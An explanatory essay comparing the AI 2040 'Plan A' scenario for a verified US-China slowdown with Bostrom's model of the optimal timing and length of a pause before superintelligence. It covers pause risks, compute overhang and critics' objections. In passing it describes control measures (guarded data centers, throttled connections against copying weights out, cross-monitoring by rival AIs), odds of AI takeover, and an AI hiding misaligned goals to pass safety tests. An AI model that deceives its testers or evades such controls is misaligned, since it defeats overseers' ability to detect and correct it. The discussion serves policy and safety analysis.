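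Postponing decisions also works only if the people in charge in the meantime can be made to give up power. A government with the only superintelligence could renew its own temporary mandate every 19 years, and each renewal would be easier than the last. Preventing this would require several suppliers of military AI, and oversight by more than one branch of government, before the transition. If those safeguards aren't ready in time, delaying AI itself may be the only way to keep the permanent decisions open.

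## Two plans for delay: AI 2040 and Bostrom's late pause

One of the most detailed plans for delaying AI is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that the best course for people alive today is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before putting it to full use.

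### The steps in AI 2040

The story recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. It departs from the present course in 2029, when an American president proposes a deal and China accepts. Both countries stop new training runs, and the owners of large data centers declare their chips. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that each country's inspectors then check the other's sites until each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its computing capacity. The deal is meant to end the race, which gives each side a reason to cut corners on safety. It also gives up the American lead. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, suggests in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this concession would appeal to China because a guaranteed tie is better than losing.

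Research resumes in 2030, but in the open. Companies publish "everything but the model weights", as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six authors, put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). Outsiders can then spot dangerous methods or discover that a company has made its AI secretly loyal to its chief executive. Openness also lets rivals catch up, so dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier. The two governments cap how capable any AI may be and raise the cap together. These steps are meant to change who holds power when superintelligence arrives.

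In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable. For about five years, huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people intend. The plan doesn't depend on trusting them. They run in guarded data centers with outside connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander accepts that such measures would fail against superintelligence, so developers stop before reaching it. The pause is meant to reduce the risk that people lose control.

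The final stage begins around 2040, once researchers are confident that they have solved alignment. Human leaders still make policy, but governments give AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons so that nobody can use them in a coup. Developers then move cautiously toward superintelligence. Alexander thinks that if the AIs advise waiting until 2100 to be sure, people should wait. The plan is meant to give many countries a say in whatever becomes permanent and to let everyone see which values the AIs have.

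*AI 2040* delays superintelligence but hardly delays the AI transition itself. By 2035, AI and robots do about 85 percent of all work, measured by its value. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the economy roughly doubles every year during the supposed slowdown. AI therefore remakes society and its politics during the extra decade, before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

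### The authors' own odds

Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the plan. In July they put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent, as Rodriguez and Cox report. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments did adopt it, but that every alternative is worse.

By October the range for adoption was 3 to 15 percent, according to Hamamoto. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, has estimated how each of several plans would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029:

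| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China's AI program and spend the larger lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Slow down at home through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

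Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the alternatives in the table. Lifland's 28 percent chance of takeover is well above Kokotajlo's 15 percent chance of catastrophe, perhaps because it covers clumsy attempts at Plan A as well as good ones.

The formula from *Beyond Existential Risk* can separate two benefits of Plan A. If a great future is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and no great future follows a takeover, then on Lifland's numbers Plan A raises the expected value from 0.10 under a race to 0.42. About 0.19 of this gain comes from the lower risk of takeover. The other 0.13, about two-fifths of the gain, comes from a higher chance that a world that avoids takeover is great, which rises from 40 to 58 percent.

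The scenario has kept changing since July. In *Introducing Plan A*, for example, the government starts paying every American $25,000 a year in 2033 to replace lost wages. In the October version, the payments start in 2032 at $45,000. The AI Futures Project added tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers depend so much on American progress that they would slow down too. Nobody has measured how much a one-sided American slowdown would slow Chinese developers.

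### Could the plan work?

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, argues that the economics of *AI 2040* is weak even if one accepts its technological forecast, and that one plainly absurd premise is enough reason to treat the whole scenario as absurd. *AI 2040* presents its economic figures as uncertain and claims confidence only in the broad picture. If growth were much slower, chip inspections could still work and researchers could still study alignment. The large payments to people without jobs would be harder to afford, though slower growth would probably also mean fewer lost jobs.

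The political objections are more serious. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen.

A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a government that believed superintelligence was near and very dangerous would probably take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands. The plan would then lose its main protection against concentrated power, which is having many competing developers. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer, because a president alarmed enough to sign the deal would also want to control AI directly.

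Another critic, the AI policy researcher Séb Krier, thinks the plan leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the opposite is true. Raising the cap in steps does let governments learn from each level of capability before allowing the next. But two rival governments would have to agree on every correction, and Europe's experience with GM crops suggests that this can be slow.

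### Bostrom's model

Kokotajlo accepts that even Plan A amounts to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Bostrom thinks risky surgery is a better comparison, because the patient will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

In the simplest version of the model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence either kills everyone or keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching lengthens the average life as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is about 40.

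If people can also wait while safety research continues, the best delay depends on four inputs:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which research reduces that risk. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

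The delay that gives the longest average life, in years, is

(1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

and if the result is negative, it is best to launch at once.

A table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 8.1 months if launching today carries a 20 percent risk and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. This delay is short because the benefits and harms of waiting are nearly equal from the start. Another year of research would remove about 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and they would have had an 80 percent chance of surviving a launch, so waiting would also lose about 2 points. If today's risk is 50 percent, a year of research removes about 5 points of risk while the deaths during that year offset little more than 1, and the best delay rises to 9.4 years.

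The precise optimum matters less than it seems. With a 20 percent risk, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting eight months adds less than one year to that. By the same formula, waiting ten years lowers life expectancy to about 1,020 years but cuts the risk of extinction from 20 to 7 percent. People alive today would lose about 9 percent of their expected lifespan, which anyone who also cares about later generations might consider a bargain. A commenter on LessWrong reran the model for people willing to give up 10 percent, and the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. (The commenter also found an error in the paper's table. With a 95 percent risk and 1 percent yearly progress, the delay should be about 31 years, not 14.)

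### Why the pause should come late

The paper's motto for a late pause is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for it comes from a more elaborate version of the model, in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system instead of its predecessors and use it as an assistant. In Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that, so it nearly halves in the first 1.3 years. At 5 percent a year, the rate some of the scenarios assume before AGI, the same reduction would take more than 12 years.

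*AI 2040* also puts its longest halt after AI has reached the level of human experts, so the two plans differ more on how long to pause than on when. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety research progresses slowly until then, which roughly matches the years from 2030 to 2035 in *AI 2040*. If launching at the start carries a 50 percent risk, the best pause after AGI is 1.3 years. At 80 percent it is 2.2 years, and it reaches the five years that *AI 2040* allows only at 95 percent. These figures again count only people now alive, discount future years by 3 percent, and allow for people's dislike of gambling with their lives.

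However, it may be a mistake to fix the length of the pause in advance. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This policy lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another.

### Who and what the model leaves out

In this model, a delay affects whether humanity survives the launch and how many people live to see it, but not how good life is afterward. The model leaves out who holds power, which laws are in force and who can get the new medicine. Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object to this. One asks what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400, which would raise average life expectancy by about four hours. Another fears that the powerful would use obedient AI to dominate everyone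 else forever, which could be worse than death.

Even a small effect of this kind would change the answer. With a 20 percent risk and no safety progress, waiting a year shortens people's expected lifespan by about 2.4 percent. If each year of waiting also made life after the transition more than 2.4 percent better, perhaps because power was less concentrated, waiting would still be worthwhile. If waiting instead helped a dictator take control, the model would underestimate the harm of waiting. Bostrom's model therefore can't settle whether a plan like *AI 2040* is worthwhile, because it omits much of that plan's benefit.

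In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only existing people, and considers mostly their well-being rather than what they want. Few people would accept a large risk of dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He also suspects that readers will remember the paper as an argument for haste, while Bostrom can say that it only explores one moral view.

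Bostrom answered similar objections on LessWrong in much the same way, saying that the paper examines one part of a more complicated ethics and that a patient can use a doctor's analysis and still make the final decision. The paper warns that it implies no particular policy, but, as another commenter points out, it also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. One commenter, by contrast, welcomed the paper because people who favor a pause rarely acknowledge how many of those now alive would die waiting for better medicine.

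Bostrom agrees with critics that progress against aging by other means would justify a longer wait. If people could expect to live for centuries without superintelligence, they would lose much less by putting it off.

### Fourteen ways a pause can do harm

The model assumes that somebody can simply set the launch date. In practice, people have to campaign for a pause, negotiate it and enforce it, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways this could go wrong.

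If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. If campaigners demand a pause and are ignored, and no disaster follows, people may ignore the next warning too. The campaign might also convince governments that AI is a prize worth racing for. It might turn some supporters violent, make AI too divisive for legislators to pass sensible rules, or lead AI companies to close ranks and sideline safety researchers.

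Developers may also continue their work in secret, or in less careful countries. If the rules exempt national security, research may move into the military, where the public sees less of it and weapons get more attention. Countries that sign a treaty may cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

Even a pause that everyone obeys has dangers. Badly written rules may add paperwork without making anyone safer. A recession could make people more hostile as they compete for scarcer resources. Everyone would be exposed for longer to threats that better AI might have reduced. Enforcement might require so much control that it pushed the world toward totalitarianism. And a short pause might become a permanent ban, much as Europe's restrictions on gene-edited crops have outlasted their original purpose.

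One LessWrong commenter replies that several of these harms would come from a failed pause, and that governments already control nuclear material without a totalitarian world state. The nuclear comparison is a good answer to the fear of totalitarianism, at least while training needs large data centers. But a failed pause can still leave people worse off than no pause, for instance by moving research into secret military projects.

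The dangers of a pause depend on who pauses. A leading company can use part of its lead for safety work without any new agency, and its pause ends when a rival catches up, but at present such leads last only months. A verified international ban avoids the military exemption, but it is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because nobody anywhere could continue the work.

### Overhang

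The remaining danger on Bostrom's list is overhang, the unused chips and methods that build up during a pause and speed up progress once it ends.

Suppose superintelligence takes 7 units of progress, and each unit of chips produces 1 unit of progress a year. The world starts with 1 unit of chips, and the stock doubles at the end of every year. Without a pause, developers make 1 unit of progress in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, so superintelligence arrives after three years.

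Now suppose that developers stop work for two years while factories keep making chips. When work resumes, there are 4 units of chips. Developers make 4 units of progress in the next year, and then, with 8 units of chips, they finish the last 3 in four and a half months. Superintelligence arrives after about 3.4 years, less than five months later than it would have without the pause. But the development work takes 1.4 years instead of three, which leaves less time to notice mistakes. People can still use the two-year pause to prepare, so it isn't necessarily wasted.

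The example assumes that doubling the number of chips always doubles the speed. If it takes four times as many chips to double the speed, the same pause delays superintelligence by about seven and a half months. If something else limits progress, such as data or experiments that take a fixed time, extra chips may hardly matter. If chip production stops with the training, either because governments forbid it or because companies won't buy chips they can't use, there is no hardware overhang and the two-year pause delays superintelligence by the full two years. Governments could also let developers bring the stored chips into use only gradually.

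*AI 2040* takes the gradual approach, since the two governments raise the cap on capability in steps. But the number of chips keeps growing throughout the scenario, so the danger returns if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that a new race might then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. The plan therefore makes the new data centers easy to destroy. China builds its own in Canada, and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal failed, Canada and the United States would try to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. No governments have tried such an arrangement, and it works only if both sides believe the chips would be destroyed.

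The governments in *AI 2040* favor progress through larger training runs over progress through better algorithms, because people can't undo the spread of a published method the way they can switch off a data center. But the plan also requires companies to publish their methods.

### An early pause or a late one?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much earlier halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and restrict dangerous research until AI development could continue safely. People could keep using present-day AI.

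Researchers can probably learn more per month during a late pause, because they can study the actual system. But this advantage depends on the system not deceiving them. Kokotajlo warns that a capable AI with the wrong goals might recognize tests and hide those goals until it no longer had to. In Bostrom's model, a system with an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails 80 percent of its tests. A deceptive system might pass nearly all of them, in which case some of the rapid safety progress after AGI would not be real. During an early pause, researchers work with AIs that are too weak to deceive them well, but may also be too different from later systems to teach them much. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade.

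Cheating is most tempting when AGI is months away, because a small secret project could win everything before inspectors found it. RAND's model suggests that agreements are easier to keep while AGI still seems distant, but an early pause has to hold for longer. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving, and once a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous AI, no inspection system could work. A LessWrong commenter predicted that somebody would build superintelligence long before 2040. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that legal research would be visible to everyone and a secret project would struggle to stay hidden. This is plausible for the first ten years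 but less so for the next twenty.

By the time of a late pause, much of the political outcome may already be settled. A few companies, or one government, would own the only AGI, and countries without it would have little to bargain with. A pause of several months might be long enough to find a fault in an AI, but not to build rival chip factories or write and ratify a constitution. *AI 2040* would spread AI among many countries from 2030 to 2035, before the long halt. Bostrom's advice to hurry through the years before AGI would leave much less time for this.

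Governments could combine the two plans by writing safeguards and spreading access to AI in the years before AGI, while keeping the option of a short pause once AGI exists. But they would have to prepare for that pause well in advance. Alexander expects the devices for checking what happens inside a data center to take one to two years to develop, so a government that started on them only after AGI arrived could not verify a pause of a few months.
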